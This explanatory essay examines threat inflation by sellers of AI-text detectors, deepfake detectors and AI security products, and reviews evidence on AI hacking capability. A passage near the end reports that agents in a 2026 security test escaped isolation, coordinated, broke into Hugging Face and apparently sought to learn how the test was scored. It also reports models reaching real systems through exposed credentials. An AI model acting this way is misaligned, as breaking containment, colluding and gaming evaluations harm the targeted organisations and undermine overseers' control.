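# Threat inflation in the market for AI detection and defense products

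## What is sold, who buys it and how errors are measured

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as more common, costly or capable than the evidence supports. The phrase comes from the study of foreign policy, where it describes governments that exaggerate the threat from an enemy, but it also applies to any market where the people who describe a danger sell protection against it.

Such a market has grown around generative AI, software that produces text, images, speech and computer code on request. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, teachers have had to wonder who wrote an essay, and banks have had to wonder whether a caller's voice is really the customer's. Three kinds of product address such worries. AI-text detectors estimate whether a language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, wrote a text. Deepfake detectors estimate whether AI made or altered an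 image, audio recording or video. AI security products protect organizations against attackers who use AI, or protect the AI systems that organizations run.

Companies that sell AI detection and defense products earn more when buyers believe that the danger is large and the product works, and buyers can seldom check either belief. Sellers therefore have a motive to exaggerate, but their claims may still be accurate, since a company that examines attacks and fakes all day may know more about them than anyone else.

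### AI-text detectors

Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking service for schools and universities, added an AI detector in 2023. GPTZero and Pangram Labs compete with it, and some editors and publishers now also run submissions through such tools.

Detectors use two basic methods to judge whether AI wrote a text. The older one measures how predictable the words are. A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, so a detector can run an essay through a model and record the probability of each word the writer chose. The less likely the words are overall, the higher the text's perplexity. Machine-written prose tends to have low perplexity. Detectors of this type usually also measure burstiness. Epoch AI, a research group that tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors, describes burstiness as how much the predictability varies across the text.

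The method's weakness is that human writing can be predictable too. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the examples of people writing in a second language, who may keep to a narrow vocabulary and familiar constructions, and of technical fields with standard phrasing. These detectors also misclassify well-known texts, which the model predicts almost word for word because they were in its training data. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) names the Declaration of Independence as one such text. Something similar may have happened to the science blogger Janelle Shane, who told NPR in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) about testing passages from her 2019 book. One detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written one passage.

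The alternative is to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts from labeled examples. Emi and Spero, who both work at Pangram Labs, started with about 28 million human documents written in 2021 or earlier. They had language models write a "mirror" of some of these, for instance by suggesting a title for a human essay and then writing a new essay under that title. The classifier learned to tell the human texts from their mirrors. Most pairs were so easy that adding more at random barely improved it. So Emi and Spero ran the partly trained classifier over the rest of the human documents, generated mirrors for the texts it wrongly flagged as AI, and trained it again with these added. This focuses the training on human writing that looks like AI writing, which is where false accusations come from. A classifier may still do badly on kinds of text that its training set lacked.

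The distinction between the two methods has become less clear. GPTZero became known for measuring perplexity and burstiness, but its *How AI detectors work* describes an additional model trained on human and AI text.

Whatever method they use, AI detectors often report their results as percentages, which may not mean the same thing from one seller to another. A teacher who reads "98% AI" will probably take it as a 98% chance that the student cheated. Schnell points out that it might instead be the share of sentences that look AI-like, a rank within some reference collection, or a raw score on a scale from 0 to 100. Turnitin's figure is the share of the document that it flags as AI-written. GPTZero estimates the probabilities that a text is human, AI or mixed, and assigns it to the most likely category.

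In education, the school pays for the detector, a teacher reads the score, and a student suffers if it wrongly flags their work. Writers face a similar risk in publishing. NPR describes a ghostwriter, Sally McGraw, whose prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample. McGraw says she wrote every word and believes she lost the larger job because of the result; the client says she chose another writer for experience and fit. Missed AI text also does harm, because honest students have to compete against it, and the Authors Guild, which represents writers, warns that readers may lose trust in authors and publishers. But false flags have little effect on the detector's buyer, so sellers are under less pressure to reduce them.

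### Deepfake detectors

Reality Defender sells software that checks phone calls, video meetings and image files. Its customers include the bank JP Morgan and government agencies in the US and the UK, according to *Reality Defender vs the deepfake era*, a profile by the cloud company AWS, which supplies some of Reality Defender's computing. Reality Defender's *Deepfake Detection with Two Lines of Code* adds media organizations to the list.

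The method resembles the trained text classifier. Regan, a vice president at Reality Defender, explains in *How Deepfake Detection Works* that the company trains separate neural networks for audio, images and video on real and manipulated media. The audio network looks for traces left by speech generators in something close to a spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies a sound contains from moment to moment. The image network examines pixel noise, texture and spatial inconsistencies. For video, the software also compares successive frames, because a fake face may flicker or drift in ways that a single frame would not show. It then combines the outputs into one result.

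GAO, the US Congress's audit office, has no product to sell. Its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2024) gives much the same account and adds the main caution, that accuracy can drop when lighting, facial expressions or sound quality differ from the training data, or when the forger used a technique that the training data did not include. A phone call on a bad line is therefore harder to check than a clean studio recording, and phone calls are a large part of what banks want to check.

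Regan presents the result as a signal for further checks, such as a second proof of identity before a payment goes out. If the bank follows that advice, a false alarm delays and annoys a genuine customer. If it blocks the account instead, the harm is greater. When the detector misses a fake, the bank or the customer loses the money. For a newsroom, the worst false alarm is probably one that leads it to reject authentic footage. In court, a detector's error could discredit a true recording or lend weight to a forged one. In both settings, the person harmed may never have heard of the detector.

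### AI security products

Darktrace, which counts 10,000 customers, sells a platform that monitors an organization's network, email, cloud services and AI tools. The platform learns the normal activity of each user and device and flags departures from it. It then groups related alerts into one incident and can take some countermeasures by itself.

Security researchers call this anomaly detection. The main alternative is signature detection, which compares activity with a list of known attacks. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which still describes the problem well, compares the two. Signature detection catches familiar attacks promptly but struggles with new ones, and its list needs constant updating. Anomaly detection can catch new attacks, but a patient intruder may gradually train the system to treat his activity as normal.

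Neither approach depends on whether the attacker used AI. A text detector classifies text as AI-generated or not, correctly or incorrectly, whereas a Darktrace alert means something unusual happened on the network. Finding out whether AI was involved takes further investigation, so the number of alerts doesn't show how many attacks involve AI.

Other products guard the customer's own AI. CrowdStrike, for example, offers to help US federal agencies monitor the AI systems they deploy and protect the data and models inside them.

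The organization that buys a security product also employs the analysts who read its alerts, so false alarms waste its own staff's time. Missed intrusions also harm people outside the organization, such as customers and patients whose records are stolen. They are harder to notice than false alarms, because an intrusion that sets off no alarm may stay hidden for months.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

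Sellers often quote a single accuracy figure, the share of all items that the product sorted correctly, but this figure leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know.

Detectors make two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of genuine items that the detector flags as AI-made. The false negative rate is the share of AI-made items that it misses. The base rate is the share of all checked items that are AI-made, and it does not depend on the detector.

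Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, of which 10% are AI-written, with a detector that catches 90% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. It flags 90 of the 100 AI essays and 9 of the 900 human ones, so about 9% of its 99 flags are on essays that students wrote themselves. If only 2% of the 1,000 essays are AI-written, the same detector flags 18 of the 20 AI essays and about 10 of the 980 human ones, and about 35% of its flags are wrong.

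| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | about 10 | 35% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 9% | 98.1% |
| 50% | 450 | 5 | 1% | 94.5% |

Accuracy, shown in the last column, is highest at the school where a flag is least trustworthy, because nearly all the essays there are human-written and the detector flags very few of them. A program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate at that school.

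In general, if *b* is the base rate, *f* the false positive rate and *m* the false negative rate, the share of flags that are wrong is

*f*(1 − *b*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *m*)*b*].

As *b* shrinks, the number of correct flags falls with it, while the number of false ones hardly changes. Schnell works through an example with a less accurate detector, which wrongly flags 5% of human-written essays and misses 5% of AI-written ones. Only about 16% of its flags are correct when 1% of essays are AI-written, compared with 95% when half are.

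Real base rates vary about as widely as those in the table. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that was probably mostly AI-generated, although the program forbade such essays. The figure was 69% for international applicants and 39% for domestic ones. At rates like those, most flags from a decent detector are correct. The same flag deserves much more doubt at a school where students seldom use AI, or in a class that writes its essays by hand and then types them up.

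In computer security, the base rate of attacks can be so low that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Axelsson imagined a small site whose computers log 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a system caught both and raised a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless events, a third of its alarms would still be false. With a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, which would be excellent for an essay detector, staff would face 100 false alarms a day and two real ones. Axelsson expected them to stop paying attention well before false alarms became that common.

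Many detectors compute a score for each text and flag those above a threshold. The seller, or sometimes the buyer, can raise the threshold so that fewer people are wrongly flagged, but the detector then misses more AI text. Schnell shows that, in general, no setting eliminates both errors, because a detector cannot tell from the words alone who wrote a text that either a person or a machine could have produced. When human and AI texts are equally common, the lowest average error any detector can achieve is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (the two sources produce the same texts equally often) to 1 (no text could come from both). A TV of 0.9 would leave an unavoidable error of 5%. Longer texts can lower this minimum by providing more evidence, which is one reason detectors tend to do worse on short passages.

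Turnitin's vice-president for AI, Josh Johnston, told Times Higher Education in *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* that the company accepts missing some AI text in order to keep false positives under 1%. That is a defensible priority for a school, but a low false positive rate alone gives little information about how much AI text the tool catches. To account for this, Emi and Spero set the threshold of each detector that had one so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, then compared how much AI text each detector caught.

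Even an honest error rate depends on what the seller counts. In response to feedback from educators, Turnitin began to distinguish the false positive rate for whole documents from the rate for single sentences, as THE Journal reported in *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). Turnitin's claimed rate of "less than 1%" applied to documents in which the tool found more than 20% AI writing. K-12 Dive noted that false positives were more frequent below that level, and Turnitin did not publish the figure. Error rates also depend on how "mixed" verdicts are counted. When Epoch AI had models imitate a particular author, Pangram missed 10% of the passages if "mixed" counted as a miss and 6% if it counted as a catch. Repeated checks increase the chance of a false flag. An honest applicant who submits five essays to a detector with a 1% false positive rate has almost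 a 5% chance of at least one false flag, assuming that the errors are independent.

### Claims about the danger and claims about the product

Darktrace makes both threat claims, which are a seller's statements about the danger, and performance claims, which are statements about the seller's own product. Its report *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) makes a threat claim in reporting that 73% of respondents say AI-powered threats already have a significant impact on their organization. The company makes a performance claim on its website, where it states that its platform detects and contains new threats an average of eight days before their public disclosure.

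The two claims need different evidence. The 73% comes from Darktrace's annual survey of 1,500 security professionals, so it reflects what they believe, and a count of investigated attacks could give a higher or lower figure. The website gives "Darktrace research" as the source for the eight days, but checking that figure would require the list of threats, the dates and the number of threats the platform missed. Either claim could be true while the other is false, since a vendor can sell a useless product against a real danger or a good product against one that hardly exists.

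A vendor's estimate of how common AI writing is can depend on its claimed error rate. K-12 Dive reported that by mid-May 2023 Turnitin's detector had processed 38.5 million submissions and rated 9.6% of them as containing more than 20% AI writing. Even if students had written every submission without AI, a false positive rate of 1% would have produced 385,000 flags. Turnitin counted about 3.7 million, so if its error rate was as low as it said, false positives made up at most roughly a tenth of the total. A reader who doubts the error rate therefore has to doubt the count too. Isley and colleagues addressed this problem by running their detector on applications from the three cycles before ChatGPT could have had much influence. It flagged almost none, so they could treat the later rise as mostly real. They think their figure is, if anything, too low, because a detector tuned to avoid false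 accusations will miss some AI text.

Threat inflation concerns the first kind of claim, judged by the evidence available when the seller made it. It need not involve lying, since a sales team can sincerely believe a figure that nobody has checked. A seller who reports good evidence fairly, including its uncertainty, and later turns out to be wrong has made an honest error rather than inflated the threat. A commercial motive doesn't make a warning false either. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when a surge in AI-written stories forced its editor, Neil Clarke, to close submissions for a time. If a detector company had warned him in 2022, based on early examples, it would have been right even though it had a product to sell.

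A claim that goes beyond the evidence available when it is made is inflated, even if it later comes true. Someone who said in December 2022 that most applicants to a policy school would soon submit AI-written essays would have had almost no evidence for it, but would have been right about at least one school within three years.

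## The case that sellers profit from exaggeration

Sellers have more reason to exaggerate when it raises sales and nobody is likely to catch it. The argument that both conditions hold for AI detection and defense products has four premises: buyers cannot tell how good a product is before they buy it, they do not find out afterwards, many of its errors harm people other than the buyer, and sellers who exaggerate seldom face a penalty. None of these holds for every product, so the argument is much stronger against some sellers than others.

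### What buyers can find out

The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how hidden quality can ruin a market. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, explain his idea with an example of 100 used cars. Fifty are good cars worth $2,000 each, and fifty are "lemons" worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which are which, but the buyers don't. The average car is worth $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price. Only lemons stay on the market, and the price falls to about $1,000.

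Anderson and Moore apply this to security software. Customers who can't tell a good $20 antivirus program from a poor $10 one might as well buy the cheaper one, so a developer who spends money on quality can't earn it back. They give this as one reason poor security products predominate.

The lemons model explains bad products better than it explains exaggeration, because Akerlof's buyers know that half the cars are lemons and refuse to pay extra for a promise that any seller could make. If school administrators reasoned like this, they would ignore the words "98% accurate" and no seller would gain by printing them. The argument therefore holds only if some buyers believe sellers' claims without checking them. That is plausible for a head teacher who has never heard of base rates, but less so for a bank with its own fraud analysts.

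Some buyers can also test the product. A school can estimate a text detector's false positive rate in an afternoon by running a few hundred essays from before ChatGPT through it and counting the flags. Security products are harder to test. Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, compares them to a burglar alarm. The owner can check that the alarm beeps, but not that it reduces burglaries. Even hiring a burglar to test it would prove little, since he might be incompetent, and the next one might try a different way in. Standard tests for security products exist, but Venture in Security's 2024 essay *Cybersecurity is not a market for lemons* says that vendors can tune their products to the tests without making them any better at stopping attacks.

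A company that buys a security product may never find out whether it works, because a year without incidents can mean that the product worked or that nobody attacked. Economists call a product like this a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it.

A year without a serious attack is only weak evidence that a security product works, as a calculation with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that an unprotected company has a 5% chance of a serious attack each year, and that it doesn't know whether its new product stops half of all attacks or none. The chance of a year without a serious attack is 95% if the product is useless and 97.5% if it works. If the company starts out considering the two possibilities equally likely, it would need about 113 such years in a row to be 95% confident that the product works.

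Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a post on Grigg's blog, quotes a survey by the research firm Forrester, which concluded that most companies did not know whether their data security programs worked. Nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. Microsoft and the security company RSA, which both sell security products, commissioned the survey.

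Quality is easier to see when attacks are frequent. Grigg contrasts Barings, a bank that looked secure until a single breach destroyed it, with the card company Visa, which survives millions of breaches a year. Visa has enough cases to see which defenses reduce its losses. A bank that runs a deepfake detector on thousands of calls a day can probably learn in the same way, because customers complain when their money disappears. Teachers get no such feedback, because a student who denies using AI may be honest or lying, and often nothing later shows which. So although essay detectors are easy to test in advance, they are hard to judge in use. Protection against rare attacks is hard to judge at either stage.

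### Who pays for errors and exaggeration

Anderson and Moore describe how an organization can suffer more fraud when it makes someone else pay for its errors. In the United States, a bank generally had to refund a disputed card transaction unless it could show that the customer was cheating. British banks mostly got away with saying their systems were secure and that customers who complained must be mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore suggest that staff grew careless because they knew nobody would take the complaints seriously.

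A school that treats a detector's flag as proof is in a similar position to those banks. It may spend heavily on detection without asking how often the detector is wrong, so a seller risks little by understating the false positive rate.

But schools do hear from the students they accuse, and from parents, lawyers and journalists. Turnitin prioritizes a low false positive rate, which would make little commercial sense if its customers didn't care about false positives.

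Part of the harm from missed attacks falls on outsiders, so companies will tend to spend too little on security products. Anderson and Moore cite the economist Hal Varian's 2000 work on antivirus software. A typical virus then used the infected computer to attack the website of a company such as Amazon. A person might pay $20 to save her own hard disk, but she was less likely to pay it to protect a rich corporation. When buyers underspend for this reason, an inflated threat claim could accidentally bring their spending closer to what would be best for everyone, but the extra money could also go to a product that doesn't work.

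The remaining premise, that exaggeration goes unpunished, has the least evidence behind it, because exaggerations that nobody catches leave no record. Still, there are reasons to expect it. Grigg notes that the contracts and disclaimers for security products often withdraw what the marketing promised, which leaves a disappointed customer with little to sue over. Claims about threats are even safer for the seller than claims about how well a product works. Someone can test a detector advertised as 98% accurate, and the US Federal Trade Commission has acted against one seller, Workado, over such a claim. But a company that paid for protection against a wave of attacks that never came will probably feel relieved, and may credit the product.

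Criticism from other experts is the main check on threat claims, and it sometimes works. MIT's business school withdrew a paper that attributed 80% of ransomware attacks to AI after such criticism. This kind of embarrassment would probably hurt a large vendor that depends on renewals more than it would hurt a little-known startup.

### Sellers who do not know either

The lemons model assumes that sellers know how good their products are. Grigg thinks security sellers usually don't. The seller knows what the product does but not what the next attacker will do, and can sell it without knowing how much security it provides. Anderson and Moore partly agree, writing that in some cases even the vendor does not know how secure its software is.

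Grigg borrows the name "silver bullet" from software engineering, where it means a product that people present as effective without any rational support for the claim. He sorts markets by who has the information:

| | Buyer knows | Buyer does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller knows** | Efficient goods | Lemons (used cars) |
| **Seller does not know** | "Limes" (insurance, where customers know their own risks better than the insurer does) | Silver bullets (security) |

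Grigg argues that if nobody knows what works, buyers copy one another. A company that suffers a breach loses whatever the attacker takes and also gets bad publicity, which its competitors make worse by pointing out how much safer they are. If the publicity costs more than the theft, the company's main aim becomes to avoid standing out.

Suppose three companies each use a different product. If one suffers a breach, the other two can say it should have bought what they bought. A company can protect itself from this criticism by buying all three products. Once every company has done so, no company gains by dropping a product, and a newcomer's product must overcome the whole group's resistance. The list of products becomes "best practice", although chance played a large part in what went onto it. Meanwhile, attackers change their methods. Grigg's example is the two-factor login that American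 banking regulators began to demand in late 2004. Within a year, before the industry had acted, someone had spotted an attack that got around it.

Venture in Security finds the same habits among more recent buyers, who look at a vendor's investors, its founders' military or intelligence backgrounds, its existing customers and perhaps even the size of its conference booth. By its account, a security team in 2024 needed a special reason not to choose CrowdStrike.

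The two accounts allow for different kinds of exaggeration. A seller of lemons knows that its claims are too high, and a regulator could help buyers by making it publish its test results. A seller of silver bullets may sincerely repeat a figure that everyone in the trade repeats. Making that seller publish its files would achieve little, because they don't show whether the figure is correct.

They also lead to different predictions. Akerlof expected sellers and buyers to find ways around the problem, and Financial Cryptography's *We pluck the lemons; you get the plums* (2007) lists guarantees, brands and chain stores among his examples. If security is a market for lemons, vendors of good products should be eager to offer warranties and submit to independent tests, and bad vendors' private figures should look worse than their advertisements. If Grigg is right, vendors should avoid warranties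 because they cannot price them. Their private figures should be about as optimistic as their public ones, and companies in the same industry should own similar products even when they face different risks. Forrester's survey offers some support for Grigg, since it found that compliance, rather than security, drove security budgets.

On his blog, Grigg proposes a more direct test, comparing suppliers' claims with their customers' incident rates. He thinks a lack of correlation would suggest that sellers are uninformed. But dishonest sellers who knew the truth could produce the same result, because good and bad vendors alike would claim to be excellent. The test would have to use what sellers privately believe, which internal test results or a lawsuit might reveal. In his 2008 essay, Grigg also suggests a survey asking vendors what they would most like to learn from a competitor. Choosing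 the customer list would support his theory, while choosing threat data would count against it. This test seems weak because almost any company would want its competitor's customer list.

The two accounts probably fit different products. Sellers of text detectors are closer to used-car dealers, because they can measure their error rates quite precisely on large collections of texts whose origin they know. However, they cannot know how well their detectors will handle the next language model. Security vendors better fit Grigg's account, but a big one could learn a lot from its customers as a group. In the example above, 10,000 companies with a useless product would suffer about 500 serious attacks a year, compared with about 250 if the product stopped half of them. A vendor could see that difference within a year if its customers reported their breaches and it had similar companies to compare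 them with. When Grigg wrote, victims had only recently begun to disclose breaches in large numbers, after a California law forced them to notify the people affected.

### What exaggeration is worth

A small model, for illustration only, shows how exaggeration pays. Suppose that a buyer will pay up to

*p* × *L* × *e*,

where *p* is the chance of an attack as the buyer sees it, *L* is the loss from an attack, and *e* is the share of the expected loss that the buyer thinks the product prevents. Grigg uses a similar formula, in which a product can reduce both the chance of an attack and the damage from it. A product that cuts the chance by a third and the damage by a quarter, for example, has an *e* of 0.5.

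With *p* at 5%, *L* at $2 million and *e* at 0.5, the buyer will pay up to $50,000. If a threat report then persuades the buyer that *p* is 20%, the limit rises to $200,000 for the same product. The buyer has learned something useful if the report is right, but may pay four times what the protection is worth if it is wrong.

Now suppose that the seller also exaggerates the product's effect, so that the buyer believes *e* is 0.8.

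| Believed chance of attack | Buyer pays up to, if *e* = 0.5 | Buyer pays up to, if *e* = 0.8 | Gain from overstating *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $80,000 | $30,000 |
| 20% | $200,000 | $320,000 | $120,000 |

Overstating the product is worth four times as much to the seller once the buyer is frightened, because the gain is proportional to *p*. A seller that already overstates its product also gains more from overstating the threat, so a buyer who catches a seller exaggerating one has some reason to check the other.

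An inflated threat claim can also make a useless product look effective. The company described earlier doesn't know whether its product stops half of all attacks or none. If it believes the yearly chance of an attack is 5%, ten quiet years should move it from even odds to about 56% confidence that the product works. If it believes the chance is 20%, the same ten years should move it to about 76%, because it expected trouble and none came. But if the true chance is 5%, about six in ten companies with a worthless product would have ten quiet years. A careful buyer would eventually doubt the 20% estimate as well.

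The model leaves out several things that would limit the gain. Competition can keep prices well below what buyers are willing to pay, in which case a scare mostly brings in more customers. A buyer about to spend $200,000 also has more reason to test the product than one about to spend $50,000. And buyers can respond to a danger without buying anything. A school that comes to believe most of its students use AI may move its essays into the exam hall and cancel its detector subscription. Detector companies do best when schools think AI writing is common but still detectable. A claim that language models now write exactly like people would raise *p* but lower *e*.

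A threat claim also benefits the seller's rivals, because it raises *p* for every product that addresses the danger, whereas a performance claim raises *e* only for the seller's own. Suppose a report raises what each of 100 buyers will pay by $150,000, or $15 million in total. A company with 40% of the market could gain up to $6 million, and one with 2% could gain up to $300,000. If the report and the campaign around it cost $1 million, only the larger company has a reason to pay for them. The smaller company does better to let others describe the danger and spend its own money claiming that its product is the best.

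Under this model, market leaders should spend the most on threat claims, along with companies that are alone in selling some type of protection and industry groups whose members share the cost. A small seller can promote a threat without also helping its competitors by describing a danger that only its own product addresses. Venture in Security describes pitches in which vendors tell security chiefs about a new breed of attack that nobody else can detect as well. A threat report can also bring its publisher free press coverage, so the number of reports a company publishes is a poor test of the model. A better test is whether market leaders mostly describe the danger in general while small companies mostly describe dangers that match their products.

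### AI developers that also sell defenses

An AI developer that sells both powerful models and protection against them can raise *p* by building more dangerous models as well as by making claims about the danger. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. Anthropic instead gave access to a coalition of companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in widely used open-source software.

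Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, called this "fear-based marketing". According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then sells a bomb shelter for $100 million, but only to customers they choose. He also said that fear was probably the most effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few trusted people, though he granted that some safety concerns were real. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, traces a routine of "scare, hype, release" back to 2019, when OpenAI described its model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, both worked on that announcement.

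The bomb shelter comparison wrongly treats the $100 million as a price. According to Platformer, it was the value of the Mythos usage credits that Anthropic gave its partners, and Anthropic donated another $4 million to open-source security. Free credits can still be a way to win customers.

Clark's comments also fit badly with the idea that Anthropic wanted to present itself as the only safe owner of such technology. On April 13, before Altman's remark, he told a conference, "This is not a special model." He predicted that other companies would have similar systems within a few months, and that Chinese models anyone could download would follow 12 to 18 months later, according to Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026).

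People could check that threat claim, and the part about other companies soon came true. In May, within weeks of Altman's remark, OpenAI itself limited its most capable security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted defenders. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) judged it roughly equal to Mythos. By late June an updated version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026).

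This is good evidence that the capability was real. It is weaker evidence of how likely an attack is, which also depends on how many attackers get such models and what they do with them. But skeptics can misjudge a danger too. In 2024, Venture in Security dismissed AI in most security products as a buzzword and cited a study that found models like GPT-4 were far from able to detect vulnerabilities in code. Two years later, two companies had models that could find and exploit such vulnerabilities.

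Amodei defended Anthropic's conduct in October 2026 in a reply to another critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. By his account, reported by Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*, Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei said that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. If so, a company that cared only about sales might have released the models sooner. But the estimate is Amodei's own, and publicity from the warning may have made up for some of the loss.

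Unlike a detector company, an AI developer can also hurt its main business by issuing warnings, because customers and governments may conclude that its own product is the danger. By June Anthropic was fighting export controls that barred it from letting foreign nationals use its models, although Axios does not say that Anthropic's warnings led to the controls. In August, in comments posted by Willison (2026), Amodei agreed that the public's negative view of AI was a big problem, but he denied that warnings from AI leaders were the primary cause and blamed a much older distrust of companies and governments. AI developers therefore have a weaker motive to inflate threats than companies that sell only protection.

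### Sellers of humanizer tools

A humanizer rewrites AI-generated text so that detectors mistake it for human writing. Some customers want to hide their use of AI, while others wrote their own work and fear that a detector will flag it anyway. For the second group, *p* in the payment model is the chance of a false accusation, so humanizer sellers gain by exaggerating how often detectors make this error, while detector sellers gain by understating it.

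Free AI Humanizer's *AI Detector Comparison 2026* (2026) is an example of this marketing. It describes a test of seven detectors on 25 human and 25 AI-generated texts and calls the results "kind of alarming". With 25 human texts, every false positive rate has to be a multiple of 4%, yet the page lists 6% for Turnitin, and three of the other six rates are also impossible. The table also understates the accuracy of two detectors. By the page's own counts, the best detector caught 23 of the 25 AI texts and flagged one human text, which makes it 94% accurate, but the table lists 88%. The counts for GPTZero imply 84%, but the table lists 78%.

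Even without these mistakes, 25 texts would be far too few. One false flag in 25 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 20%. The page applies its 6% to a university with 50,000 students and concludes that about 3,000 would face a false accusation each semester. This assumes that every student is innocent and submits one paper, and that every flag leads to an accusation.

The page then advises students to "optimize for beating Turnitin specifically" and names a humanizer for this. The advice is hard to reconcile with the page's claim that detectors "aren't very good in the first place", since someone who wants to hide AI writing needs a humanizer only if detectors catch it fairly often. Humanizer sellers do best when customers believe detectors are good at catching AI text but also tend to flag human text.

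## The case that sellers' warnings deserve more trust

Security companies, AI developers, some industry analysts and the makers of the better detectors say that the danger is growing quickly, that companies selling protection are often the first to see it, and that a buyer who waits for disinterested proof may get it too late. They also think that a company that depends on renewals has good reason not to be caught exaggerating. Their claim that the danger is growing is the strongest, because much of the evidence for it comes from people who don't sell protection.

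### How well AI can attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what new models can do. One test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

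This network was an easy target because it had no security staff, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the attack started from inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Later models did better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. But in 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also took over a second network, which no earlier model had taken over.

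AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberate weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 11 successes in 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 in 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. These results are unlikely to be luck, since a model that succeeded three-quarters of the time would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

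The result still doesn't show that a criminal with the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a real company, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main reasons. AISI tested the models without OpenAI's safeguards, and a setup error gave them roughly the access of an intruder who already had a foothold. The network had automated defenses but nobody watching and responding. But AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the model might have passed a harder test.

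AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time human experts need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, or about sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, but it is unclear by how much, because only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

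Simulated networks may differ from real ones in ways that matter, so tests on real software are a useful check. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes testing models against current commercial software and hardware without planting any flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 30% of the medium ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, had succeeded on about 15% of each.

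AI agents have also carried out at least one serious break-in at a real company. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The nonprofit evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

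Other developers had similar accidents. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. These incidents are good evidence that AI agents can get into live systems, but they provide little evidence of how often criminals use such agents. Because the methods were basic, ordinary precautions would probably have stopped many of the incidents.

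How soon criminals get comparable models depends largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't monitor how people use them, and users can remove the safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of them 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of 6 to 7 months.

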